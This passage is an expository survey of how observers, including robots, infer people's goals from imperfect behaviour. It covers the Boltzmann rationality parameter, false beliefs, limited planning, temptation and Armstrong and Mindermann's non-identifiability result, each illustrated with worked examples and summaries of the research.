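The same person can need a different β for each kind of task. Ghosal and colleagues had seven people steer through a grid with slippery controls, a hard task, and choose the better of two finished paths, an easy one. Fitting β improved the inferences from steering but made no difference for the comparisons, where people's answers were already close to perfect. Fitting β helped most when the algorithm could choose which kind of question to ask. Seven people is a small sample, and the method assumes that people pursue an assigned goal as reliably as their own.

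A demonstration can reveal more than a comparison because the person picks one path out of all possible paths, but in the simulations it did so only when the person was reliable. At low β, comparisons revealed more, even when the person was equally reliable at both tasks. A very noisy person will probably demonstrate a path that fits many goals, whereas the algorithm can choose two paths whose comparison is likely to be informative.

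Reliability also varies from place to place, so the woman may be reliable on familiar streets and erratic at a confusing junction. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes a separate β for each state, described by the same features as the reward. The calculation stays manageable because it can reuse the usual methods for learning rewards from states. But the model multiplies β and reward in every state, so the scale ambiguity now arises at every junction. If she seems indifferent at one of them, she may be careless there or may not mind which way she goes. With data from only one person, the observer could even swap the weights for reliability and reward without changing the predictions.

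Lerner proposes watching several people who have the same goal but are reliable in different places. The part they share should then be the reward. This could still go wrong if everyone is careless at the same confusing junction, because their carelessness would look like a shared lack of interest. Lerner ran few of the planned experiments. In a small simulated grid, the method seemed to recover the settings of actors who chose by the model's own rule, but there are no results for real people.

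### The cost of a wrong β

In the table above, an observer who overestimates β can mistake a slip for an errand, and one who underestimates it takes longer to recognize a real errand. Suppose an ordinary walker with a β of 0.5 takes the detour by mistake. An observer who knows her β gives the errand a probability of 24%, but one who assumes a β of 2 gives it 99%. Now suppose that she does have the errand and her β is 2. An observer who assumes 0.5 gives the errand a probability of only 24% after the first detour, but 92% after the third.

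Ghosal and colleagues prove part of this. After a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function is at most exp(−β × the reward lost), so it falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They go too far in also arguing that a low β does no harm when the actor is perfect, because the true reward function will still be among those that fit best. Their proof compares only the numerator of the Boltzmann formula and ignores the sum in the denominator. Suppose a woman who always chooses the best action has an errand worth 5 units and takes the detour every day. At any β above 0, those detours would be more probable if the errand were worth 50. The observer would correctly infer that she has an errand but overestimate how much it matters to her.

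In experiments, it was still safer overall to underestimate β slightly than to overestimate it. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) simulated actors with four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, and analysed each actor's choices under all four values. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and measured how closely the learner matched the actor's probability of taking the best action. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a less reliable actor than the real one. The result may not carry over to people, because the experiments used grid worlds and actors who chose by the Boltzmann formula. The algorithm also needs β to be set in advance, and they leave inferring it to future work.

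Underestimating β can do harm when the algorithm decides what to ask. In one simulation by Ghosal and colleagues, people had a β of 10 for comparisons and only 0.1 for demonstrations. An algorithm that assumed a β of 1 for both undervalued the comparisons and chose worse questions. Using the correct β to choose questions made a large difference in this simulation.

### A low β as a warning

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) infers β together with the goal, and treats a low β as a sign that no goal on the list explains what the person did. People guide a robot arm to show it how to carry a cup from a cupboard shelf to a table. The robot's model includes three features that a person might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away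 from a laptop. Each possible goal is a vector of weights on these features, scaled to length 1 so that values of β are comparable between goals.

The robot considers 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and starts by treating all 171 combinations as equally probable. After a demonstration, it calculates the path's cost under each set of weights and compares this with the costs of 1,500 other paths. If the demonstration has a much lower cost than most of the other paths under one set of weights, a high β makes the demonstration probable, and the combination of those weights with a high β gains probability.

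If the demonstration looks no better than a typical path under any set of weights, a high β would make it very improbable, so the robot comes to consider the lowest values of β more likely. At a low β, every set of weights predicts almost the same behaviour, so a demonstration the robot can't explain barely changes its beliefs about the weights, and it doesn't need a separate rule for ignoring such demonstrations. Its designers can also have it stop and ask for help when β is low for every set of weights.

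Twelve people guided the arm in each test. When the instruction was to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights and a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. One good demonstration gave a β of 100. All 12 together gave the same weights but a β of only about 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop. When the instruction was to keep the cup away from the person's body, which wasn't among the three features, the robot inferred a low β and no clear preference among the weights.

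This calculation is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing it. For such corrections, Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. The robot finds the smallest push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount, and then estimates

β = k / (2λ × (E − E_min))

Here E is the squared size of the actual push, E_min is the squared size of the smallest one, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much people mind the effort. Suppose someone twists the cup upright and this happens to bring it closer to the table. If she had wanted it closer, pushing straight down would have been easier, so the estimate of β is low. The robot converts this estimate into a probability that the push concerned a feature it knows, and the lower that probability, the less it changes its weights. The researchers calibrated this step by recording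 pushes by 12 other people whose aims they knew.

Another 12 people then corrected the robot with and without this safeguard. In two tasks, the robot's model included the feature that needed correcting, and the safeguard made no significant difference to how close the robot came to the intended behaviour. In the other two, the model lacked that feature, and the safeguard brought the robot significantly closer (p ≈ 0.001). People also reported fewer unwanted changes to things the robot had been doing correctly.

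But they didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because the safeguard doesn't add the missing feature. A robot that has no feature for a cup's angle can avoid learning the wrong lesson from someone who straightens the cup, but it can't learn to hold it upright.

### A noisy person or an incomplete model?

A low β alone doesn't show whether the person is unreliable or the list of goals is too short. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing goal from an actor who doesn't choose by the Boltzmann formula.

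In one of their tests, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, and most lowered it gradually. The robot measured closeness by adding up the distance to the table along the whole path, so its ideal path dropped straight to the tabletop and stayed there. Single demonstrations therefore looked unreliable and left the goal uncertain, which was close to a false alarm because the robot's model included distance to the table. The robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the right weights clearly.

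The opposite error, inferring a wrong goal with a high β, is more dangerous because the robot has no sign that it is wrong. In another test, people again kept the cup away from their bodies but began from a different position, and some of their paths also happened to stay well away from the laptop. The robot inferred from these paths, with a high β, that the people were protecting the laptop. Other people's paths did not avoid the laptop, and the robot correctly gave those demonstrations a low β. Such coincidences become more likely as the list of goals grows, since more wrong goals might fit. Varying the demonstrations reduces the risk, because one wrong goal would have to fit them all.

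An observer could also test the person on a goal it knows. Most people's actions fit a high β when they were avoiding the laptop. If the same people's actions fit a low β on a task of similar difficulty, clumsiness is a poor explanation, and the observer should suspect that it is missing a goal.

Consistency is another clue, and the value of β does not show it. If the woman takes the detour on ten clear mornings out of ten, the best-fitting β in a model with no errands is 0, the lowest possible value, at which she is equally likely to take either route. Even then, the probability of ten detours in a row is only 1 in 1,024, so her behaviour is too regular for any amount of noise to explain.

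### Faults in the formula

Real mistakes often repeat because their cause persists, but the formula makes each error independent of the last. Fitting β can partly make up for this. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, fitting β improved inferences about short-sighted people but not about over-optimistic ones.

The formula's predictions also depend on how the observer counts the options. In a standard example from economics, a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus the other half. If the bus company paints half its buses blue, the formula predicts that she will use the car, the red bus and the blue bus a third of the time each, even though the paint gives her no reason to drive less. This follows from Luce's rule, which keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at one to one. In terms of random utility, the mistake is to treat the random shifts in utility as independent,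 because on a morning when she dislikes red buses, she also dislikes blue ones. Economists can avoid this mistake by grouping similar options and modelling the choice between groups first.

The same thing happens with routes. Suppose a detailed map distinguishes 100 versions of the woman's detour, according to where she crosses the road. An ordinary walker with a β of 1 then takes some version of the detour 65% of the time, compared with 2% when the map shows only one. The observer could compensate by raising β, but β would then reflect the map's detail as well as her reliability. The robot arm has a similar weakness, because its β depends on which 1,500 paths it uses for comparison. Bobu and colleagues say that their way of choosing the paths works in practice but has no theoretical justification.

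Often the observer doesn't know what the options were. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who guesses them wrongly may infer the wrong reward. The unseen wall is one such case, because the observer's sum still includes the route it blocked.

Tan and colleagues argue that models should be richer because people's errors aren't just noise. People respond to the wording of a choice, weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Adding known biases to the model one by one would miss those that psychologists haven't discovered. Tan and colleagues would rather start from *resource rationality*, the idea that many apparent errors come from sensible use of limited time and mental effort. A habit, for instance, saves the work of planning. On this view, a decision made after long thought is better evidence of what someone wants than a hurried one, but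 a model with a single β gives both the same weight.

The main defence of the simple model is that it is tractable. Jeon and colleagues show that the same formula can handle comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and even someone switching a robot off. The observer needs only a list of options and the robot behaviour that each one stands for. When someone switches the robot off, for example, the options are to let it finish its path or to stop it where it is. A resource-rational model also requires the observer to specify what the person considered and how much time or effort the thinking took, which may be no easier to infer from behaviour than β.

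How much the model loses by being simple depends on the task. When someone compares two clearly different paths, the options are known and mistakes are rare, so a richer model adds little. In a long demonstration, habits and awkward controls can affect the path at many more points, and the observer has to guess which other paths the person could have taken. Ghosal and colleagues argue for fitting β, but they also caution against having robots treat all human behaviour as Boltzmann-rational.

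## Mistakes that are neither random nor intended

Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit keeps making the same mistake. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this example to show the risk of treating repeated mistakes as noise. Under the Boltzmann formula, the option a person takes most often always has the highest value. If the smoker accepts 19 of every 20 cigarettes, the formula implies that smoking is worth 2.9 units more than abstaining at β = 1, and any other positive β gives the same order. An observer who relies on the formula may therefore predict the next cigarette well but still be wrong about what the smoker wants.

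Random errors also don't favor one direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who misjudges how long a paper will take. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes the error is random can't tell which, but one who knows that people usually underestimate how long things take can correct for that bias.

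Errors like these are hard to classify as hidden constraints, hidden goals or noise. They follow a pattern, so they aren't noise, and the smoker would rather not smoke, so a hidden goal is a poor description too. A hidden constraint comes closer, because a bad memory limits people in a way the observer can't see. But a wall makes the detour the best route available, whereas a woman who has forgotten the direct route could still take it if someone reminded her. A reminder wouldn't help the smoker, who already knows it is possible not to smoke.

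The word "bias" obscures these differences. *What are biases anyway? Multiple type signatures*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes an attempt to build toy models of biased actors. There were many ways to build them, and none seemed universal, because the word covers very different kinds of thing. It is more useful to ask which part of planning an error changes.

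### Acting on a false belief

Suppose the woman has heard that her street may be closed. If she tries it and finds a barrier, she will spend 3 minutes reaching it, 3 minutes coming back and 9 minutes on the detour. If she thinks the street is closed with probability p, the direct route takes 5 + 10p minutes on average, so the 9-minute detour is better when p is above 0.4. If she also has an errand on the detour worth 2 minutes to her, the detour is better when p is above 0.2. An observer who sees her take the detour therefore has to infer her belief and her errand jointly.

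Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people do this. In their animations, a student looks for lunch at a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck, but the campus has only two parking spots. He sees the Korean truck in the near spot but walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. The walk would have been wasted if he had wanted Korean food all along. Viewers judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck was nowhere in the scene.

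In the model, the actor starts with a probability for each arrangement of trucks and updates it whenever something comes into view. It then plans a route based on those beliefs, with a small cost for each step, and chooses by the Boltzmann formula. To work backwards, the observer considers many combinations of beliefs and desires, and calculates

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

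where the percept is what the actor sees. The student's walk past the Korean truck is probable only if he likes another truck better and thinks it may be in the far spot. Once he has seen the Lebanese truck and turned back, that leaves the Mexican one.

Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed at the start. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the path of someone looking for a favourite food cart, and had to work out where three carts stood. They knew his order of preference, and that his two favourites might be closed. In one case, he looked at the north cart, checked the west one and returned to the north. People inferred from his movements that his favourite was in the west and must have been closed, a constraint that only he could see.

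The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's judgements.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Places of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Actor always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Simple cues from movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model without false beliefs also does worse at inferring desires, as expected if people infer beliefs and desires together. The simple cues matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but only after the researchers fitted ten separate weights to people's answers. For the second experiment, they had to fit 48 new weights.

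Leaving out false beliefs made the actor look noisier in the second experiment but less noisy in the first. In the second experiment, the model whose actor knows everything fitted best at a β of 0.25, compared with 1.5 for the full model. In the first, the values were 9.0 and 2.5. A low β is therefore an unreliable sign that the observer has overlooked a false belief. The experiments also provide little evidence about behaviour that false beliefs can't explain, because Baker and colleagues excluded five of the first experiment's 78 scenarios from the analysis for being inconsistent with a rational actor.

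People can also acquire false beliefs by forgetting. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, give the example of someone who looks for a mislaid phone in several places that seem senseless but are each reasonable given what the person remembers. In their model, people's memories of past observations decay at different rates. The actor forms beliefs from these decayed memories and acts on those beliefs as well as it can.

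The algorithm was tested in a simulated maze where the actor sees an object, has to remember it and must then choose the matching arm of a T-junction. It recovered the actor's memory capacity from fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could use such an estimate to decide whether someone needs a hint or has to be told which way to go. But the algorithm was given the maze and how memories decayed, and only had to estimate how severe the decay was. An observer of a real person would know neither in such detail.

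### Planning only part of the way

People can also have accurate beliefs but fail to think them through. Someone who leaves the house without keys still knows that the door locks. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models such people as planning a little way ahead, carrying out that part of the plan and then planning again.

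Each time the actor plans, it draws a random search budget, the largest number of states it will examine. Very small and very large budgets are unlikely. The actor tends to explore states that seem to lie on the shortest route to the goal, judging by the distance covered so far plus a rough estimate of the distance remaining. When the budget runs out, it heads for the last state it examined. Only the planning is random, and the actor follows the resulting plan exactly.

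The observer's algorithm, called sequential inverse plan search, runs this process for many hypotheses at once:

1. It draws a set of possible goals, each of which starts with an empty plan.
2. After each observed step, it extends a hypothetical plan only if that plan has run out or the actor has reached a state the plan did not include.
3. It gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted what the actor did.
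4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it copies the strong ones and drops the weak ones. It can also bring back a discarded goal or revise a plan from about the point where it stopped matching the actor's path.

This saves a great deal of work, because the observer doesn't need to know the best route to every goal in advance.

The main test was a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors. Each key can open only one door. In one example, the actor picks up a key, sets off and then goes back for another key. The algorithm first rates the yellow gem as the most likely goal, then switches to the blue one when the actor turns back, because only the blue gem requires the second key. An observer with a Boltzmann model can explain walking back as a series of small slips, so this observer continues to favour the yellow gem.

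In another example, the actor uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, and can then never reach the gem. A perfect planner that wanted the blue gem would have collected two other keys first, but a planner with a small budget may take the door that seems to bring it closer. The algorithm can therefore infer the goal even after the plan has failed, when the actor most needs help.

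In a pilot study, eight people judged the actor's goal at regular intervals along ten paths, six of which contained a mistake or a failure. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the algorithm's and 0.51 with a Boltzmann model's. But the sample was tiny, and the researchers appear to have left the Boltzmann model's β at 1 rather than fitting it to people's answers, so a poor setting may explain some of the gap. The algorithm also did reasonably well on paths made by five real people, ranking the right gem first 79% of the time at the three-quarter point.

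Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, explain why no setting of β can represent limited planning. Suppose someone goes to an orange star when the path to it is easy to find, and goes to a blue star instead when the path to the orange one is just as long but harder to work out. The Boltzmann formula depends only on the true value of each option, which is the same in both cases, so it must predict the same choice. An observer who recognises the planning limit can help with a short hint about which way to turn first.

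Their method infers a person's planning budget together with the person's goals. It relies on planning procedures that can stop at any time and still give an answer. A search 20 steps deep passes through every shallower search, so the observer can test all 20 budgets with no more searching than the largest requires. In simulated mazes, the method predicted 44% of the actors' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered the actors' budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model gave much the same β to actors that looked one step ahead and actors that looked 20 ahead. This was an easy test, because the simulated actors planned exactly as the method assumed.

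With human data, the gains in prediction almost disappeared. One test used about 47,000 rounds of a game in which one player describes a colour and another tries to pick it out. The method identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time when it grouped players by skill, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann model. When it grouped rounds by difficulty, it did slightly worse than the Boltzmann model. In chess, it predicted about 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% at best for a model that varied how much players relied on searching ahead and 42.1% for a model with no search.

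The budgets themselves were more informative, rising with the chess player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move. A planning budget can therefore help an observer explain the moves while barely improving predictions of them. This matters to someone choosing how to help, since a weak player needs different help from a careless one.

People may also make mistakes because their attention is limited and they plan with a simplified picture of a scene, as when a driver overlooks a parked car. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recovers what simulated drivers tended to overlook in scenes from real traffic. It does not yet estimate the attention of real drivers or account for other biases.

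### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Someone who turns back for their keys one step out of the door probably moved too soon, while someone who turns back at the bus stop probably failed to plan. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) give this example in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* and add another kind of mistake, in which the person briefly pursues a muddled version of the goal. Their model extends sequential inverse plan search. At each step, the actor has a small chance of confusing its goal with a similar one, or of recovering from that confusion. It plans with limited computation and occasionally does something other than what it planned.

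In their first experiment, 18 people watched 16 paths through the maze of doors, keys and gems. The full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgements of the goal. In one path, the actor wants the red gem but uses up its keys in the wrong order. When the actor opened the first door, people recognised the red gem as the goal, even though the actor could no longer reach it. At that moment, the Boltzmann model's probability for the red gem fell and its probability for the yellow gem, the only one still within reach, rose.

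Alanqary and colleagues chose the Boltzmann model's β to match people's answers as closely as possible, which makes this a fairer comparison than the earlier pilot. The best value was 0.125, the lowest they tried, meaning the model matched people's judgements best when it treated the actor as very erratic.

In the second experiment, 27 people watched an actor stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When the actor built "paer", people concluded that the actor meant "pear". The Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to build from that point. The full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.86 overall, and its advantage was clearest for misspellings.

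It was not the best model for every kind of mistake. In the maze, models that allowed only mistaken actions did slightly better when the actor had just taken a few false steps. Noise also adequately describes a planning mistake that someone corrects quickly. With the blocks, the Boltzmann model did well even on mistaken plans, probably because the actor had to undo only one or two moves.

Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people intuitively distinguish the kinds of mistake, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that people can infer the goal despite mistakes. After the last two clips, they asked people whether the actor had made a mistake. Nobody reported a mistake when there wasn't one. People noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% of those with the blocks. But they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time, so an observer can apparently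 work out what someone wants without being able to say what went wrong.

### Giving in to temptation

Some people know the facts, plan ahead and still do what they had planned not to do. Evans and colleagues model this with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value. At k = 1, with d in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, the person reverses that second preference and takes the $100.

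In the main example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Another branch of the shop was closer to where she started, so if she had wanted a donut from the beginning, she took a needlessly long route. The numbers below are invented and leave out noise and the effort of walking. Each meal has one utility when she eats it and another one step later.

| | On eating | One step later | Total | Value from the start | Value at the donut shop's door |
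|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut, 5 steps from the start | 10 | −7 | 3 | 0.67 | 6.50 |
| Café, 7 steps from the start | 2 | 8 | 10 | 1.14 | 2.67 |

At the starting point, Alice values the café more than the donut. She also values it more than a donut from the closer branch, which is four steps away and worth 0.83, so she sets out for the café. At the donut shop's door, the pleasure of eating is immediate and the regret is still a step away, so she chooses the donut.

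Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee this. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her own future choices correctly. She takes a nine-step route to the café that avoids the donut shop. Judged from the start, this route is worth 0.93, still more than either donut. It is the only way she will get to the café, although it looks wasteful on a map.

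An observer who allows only for noise sees Alice end up with a donut and concludes that she prefers donuts. Her route then looks like a mistake, so the observer lowers β or decides that she likes this branch better than the closer one. If she does the same every day, noise becomes a poor explanation, and the observer grows more certain that she likes this branch better. The same observer has to explain Beth's detour as noise or a taste for long walks.

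An observer who allows for temptation would instead take the same walk as evidence that Alice values the café more than the donut overall, but not overwhelmingly more. If the café's later benefit were below about 5, she wouldn't have set out for it, and if it were above about 23, she would have resisted the donut.

Evans and colleagues then considered someone who went to the donut shop twice and the café once, taking the long route to the café. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A model that left out temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. This is compatible with an even split, so it is only weak evidence that most people would infer a preference for the café. But far fewer should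 have given that answer if people simply took the more frequent choice as the preferred one.

The model also assumes that the undiscounted total is what Alice really values, so her plan counts for more than her choice at the door. Her behaviour can't show whether this assumption is correct. It seems right for a smoker who regrets smoking, but less obviously right for someone who is glad to have stopped for a donut.

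Even this one bias can be modeled in several ways. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes a person for whom a gym membership is worthwhile only if they exercise, and whose preferences change once they have bought it. Whether they buy it depends on whether they foresee the change. Choosing the wrong model of the bias can be as harmful as ignoring it. In simulations reported in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018), an observer who mistook sophisticated actors for naive ones misread their preferences, while one who made the opposite mistake still inferred the correct order of preferences.

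### People who are still learning what they like

All these models assume that the actor knows what it likes. Someone new to films may watch comedies and westerns for months before discovering a love of thrillers. The early choices are neither random mistakes nor evidence of a lasting taste for those genres. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a learner. The learner finds out how good each choice was, while the observer sees only the choices.

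The answer depends on how the person learns. They may be a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss compared with always taking the best option shrinks towards zero. For example, their total loss might be at most 10 units after 100 films and 100 units after 10,000, so that the limit on the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per film. The observer can then simply guess that the learner's favourite is whatever they chose last. Each guess is as good as the learner's previous choice, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guesses lose at most one unit more in total than the learner does.

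But the observer can't learn how much this person likes everything else. Someone who always watches thrillers has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy all films equally. Their choices are the same in both cases, so the observer's estimate must stay badly wrong in at least one of them, however many choices the observer sees.

An observer can learn more from someone who chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates that gradually become accurate. Suppose this person starts with no idea what they like and watches ten films from each of three genres. They then settle into watching thrillers 80% of the time and the other two genres 10% each. At β = 1, these later frequencies mean that a thriller is worth 2.08 units more than a film from either of the other genres. An observer who counts every film puts the difference at 1.36 after 100 films and 1.99 after 1,000, because the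 early experiments affect the estimate less as the person watches more films.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in this way if the learner's own errors shrink fast enough, the observer knows β and the learner keeps trying every option. Estimates for rarely chosen options improve slowly. These are mathematical results, without experiments on people. The researchers acknowledge a tension in the second kind of learner, because choosing exactly by the Boltzmann formula requires knowing the value of every option, which a learner doesn't know.

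### The cost of allowing for more mistakes

Each of these models can explain behaviour that would be misinterpreted if treated as noise, but each also gives the observer another way to explain behaviour that had a different cause. Evans and colleagues found this with Alice's and Beth's walks. People who had already seen the walker choose the café on other days mostly explained the walks by temptation. People who knew nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge, and had to write their own explanations, more often proposed false beliefs or ordinary preferences, for instance that Beth had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed.

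An observer's ability to tell such explanations apart depends on the task. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) simulates actors who pay to uncover rewards on a branching tree and then choose a path through it. The observer tries to infer how far ahead they plan and how much they remember. Some trees reveal these differences, while others produce ambiguous behaviour. For example, a tree only two steps deep can't show whether an actor is able to plan three steps ahead. No single tree was best for every purpose.

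The original walking example had no false beliefs. Suppose that 5% of walkers, who would otherwise have been ordinary walkers, believe the direct route is closed whether or not it is, and always take the detour. Their belief is false if there is no wall. After one detour, the probability of a wall is 0.29, compared with 0.40 in the original example, and the probability of an errand is 0.26, compared with 0.35. The probability of a false belief is 0.27. After three detours, the probabilities are 0.38 for a wall, 0.36 for a false belief, 0.24 for an errand without a wall and 0.02 for a noisy walker without a wall. An observer who ignored false beliefs would put the probability of a wall at 0.58 after the same three detours. Watching for more mornings won't change the ratio between the probabilities of a wall and a false belief, because both make every detour certain. The walker needs different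 help in each case.

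## Why behaviour alone cannot settle the explanation, and what else can

Observing more detours cannot show whether a wall or a false belief explains them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove more generally that even an observer who knew what the woman would do in every possible situation could not work out what she wants without assuming something about how she chooses.

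### Any goal can produce any behaviour

Behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how that person chooses, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 cannot work out either number, because almost any first number fits with a suitable second. The woman may want to reach work quickly but choose routes badly, or she may want a long walk and choose routes well. For any goal the observer proposes, some way of choosing would produce exactly these walks.

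In symbols, π is her policy, R is a reward function with values from −1 to 1, and p is a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p produces π when given R. The proof is to let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore places no restriction on R.

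The observer in this theorem knows π completely, including what the woman would do in situations that never arise, so more data cannot help. The observer also knows the environment, so the ambiguity between goals and errors remains even when there are no hidden constraints. This ambiguity is worse than the scale ambiguity in the Boltzmann formula, which leaves the order of a person's preferences intact. It is also worse than the ambiguity about a perfect planner seen in only a few environments, which an observer can reduce by watching the planner in more of them.

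### Absurd explanations that fit perfectly

Three pairs fit any behaviour whatever, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

| Pair | What the woman wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing, since everything is worth 0 | She follows π regardless of what she wants |
| (p_g, R_π) | To do what she does: 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
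| (−p_g, −R_π) | Not to do what she does: −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The middle row extends "he just wanted to move like that" from one dance to a whole life.

A fourth explanation, the reversed pair, starts from a sensible one. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

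−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

If the woman's behaviour fits the explanation that she wants to be on time and mostly succeeds, it also fits the explanation that she wants to be late and consistently fails. For a single choice under the Boltzmann formula, switching between these explanations means changing the signs of both β and Q, which leaves β × Q unchanged.

### What the ambiguity can cost a helper

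A helper who doesn't know the reward function might hope to find a cautious course of action that can't go badly wrong. The regret of the helper's policy h is how far it falls short of the best possible result:

Reg(h, R) = V*(R) − V(h, R)

Here V*(R) is the highest value that any policy could achieve under R, and V(h, R) is the value that h achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals. In the adapted version, whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

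To see why, take the reward function R with the widest gap between its best and worst results. Under R, the helper's result falls short of the best by some amount. Under −R, R's worst result becomes the best, so the same result falls short by its distance from R's worst. The two shortfalls add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

Suppose a colleague is placing the woman's desk and doesn't know whether she values the window at 1 and the door at −1, or the reverse. Putting the desk by the window could leave her 2 units worse off than if it were in her preferred spot. Putting it halfway, at a value of 0, leaves her 1 unit worse off in either case, and no other choice guarantees a smaller loss.

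### Why simplicity may not help

The natural response to such absurd explanations is Occam's razor, which was the reason to reject the cubic formula for MacKay's number sequence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They prove one part of their argument against the razor and only make the other part plausible.

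They prove that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair. The proof starts with the shortest program that specifies a compatible planner and reward function. An added instruction runs the planner on the reward function, which gives π. A few more instructions wrap π in a planner that ignores its input and attach a reward of 0. If these additions take at most c bits, the shortest program for the pair (p_π, 0) is at most c bits longer than the one for the simplest pair. Similar steps produce the other two degenerate pairs, and the reversed pair needs little more than two minus signs.

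The other part is a conjecture that any explanation people would call reasonable is much longer. It has to specify how far the person falls short of what they want, which varies between situations. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In the degenerate pairs, the shortfall is zero everywhere or the same at every step. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that centuries of work on human rationality have not produced a simple account of it. If the conjecture is true, an observer who favours simple explanations will choose an absurd one over a reasonable one.

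### How far the argument holds

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a contrived language, the true explanation could be the single character "0" and every rival could be enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the wrapping instructions be short, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A referee for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, asked in a published report for an upper limit on the corresponding constant in the submitted version.

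The size of c matters because the usual simplicity prior halves a program's probability for every extra bit. If the wrapping takes 100 bits, a degenerate pair is about 10³⁰ times less probable than the pair it was built from. That difference would be enough to reject the degenerate pairs if the simplest pair were the reasonable one.

The reasonable pair could still be the simplest. Every degenerate pair contains π, so its program needs some way of producing π. If the shortest way to produce a person's behaviour is to simulate what the person wants and how they plan, each degenerate pair is the reasonable pair plus a wrapper. The arguments for the conjecture show that a reasonable explanation is long, but not that anything shorter produces the same behaviour. A similar argument would also seem to rule out identifying the laws of physics, since "the law is that exactly these events happen"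 fits any history. Physicists can at least test laws by experiment, whereas two pairs that fit the whole of π predict the same thing about everything the woman would ever do, so data can't decide between them, but simplicity might.

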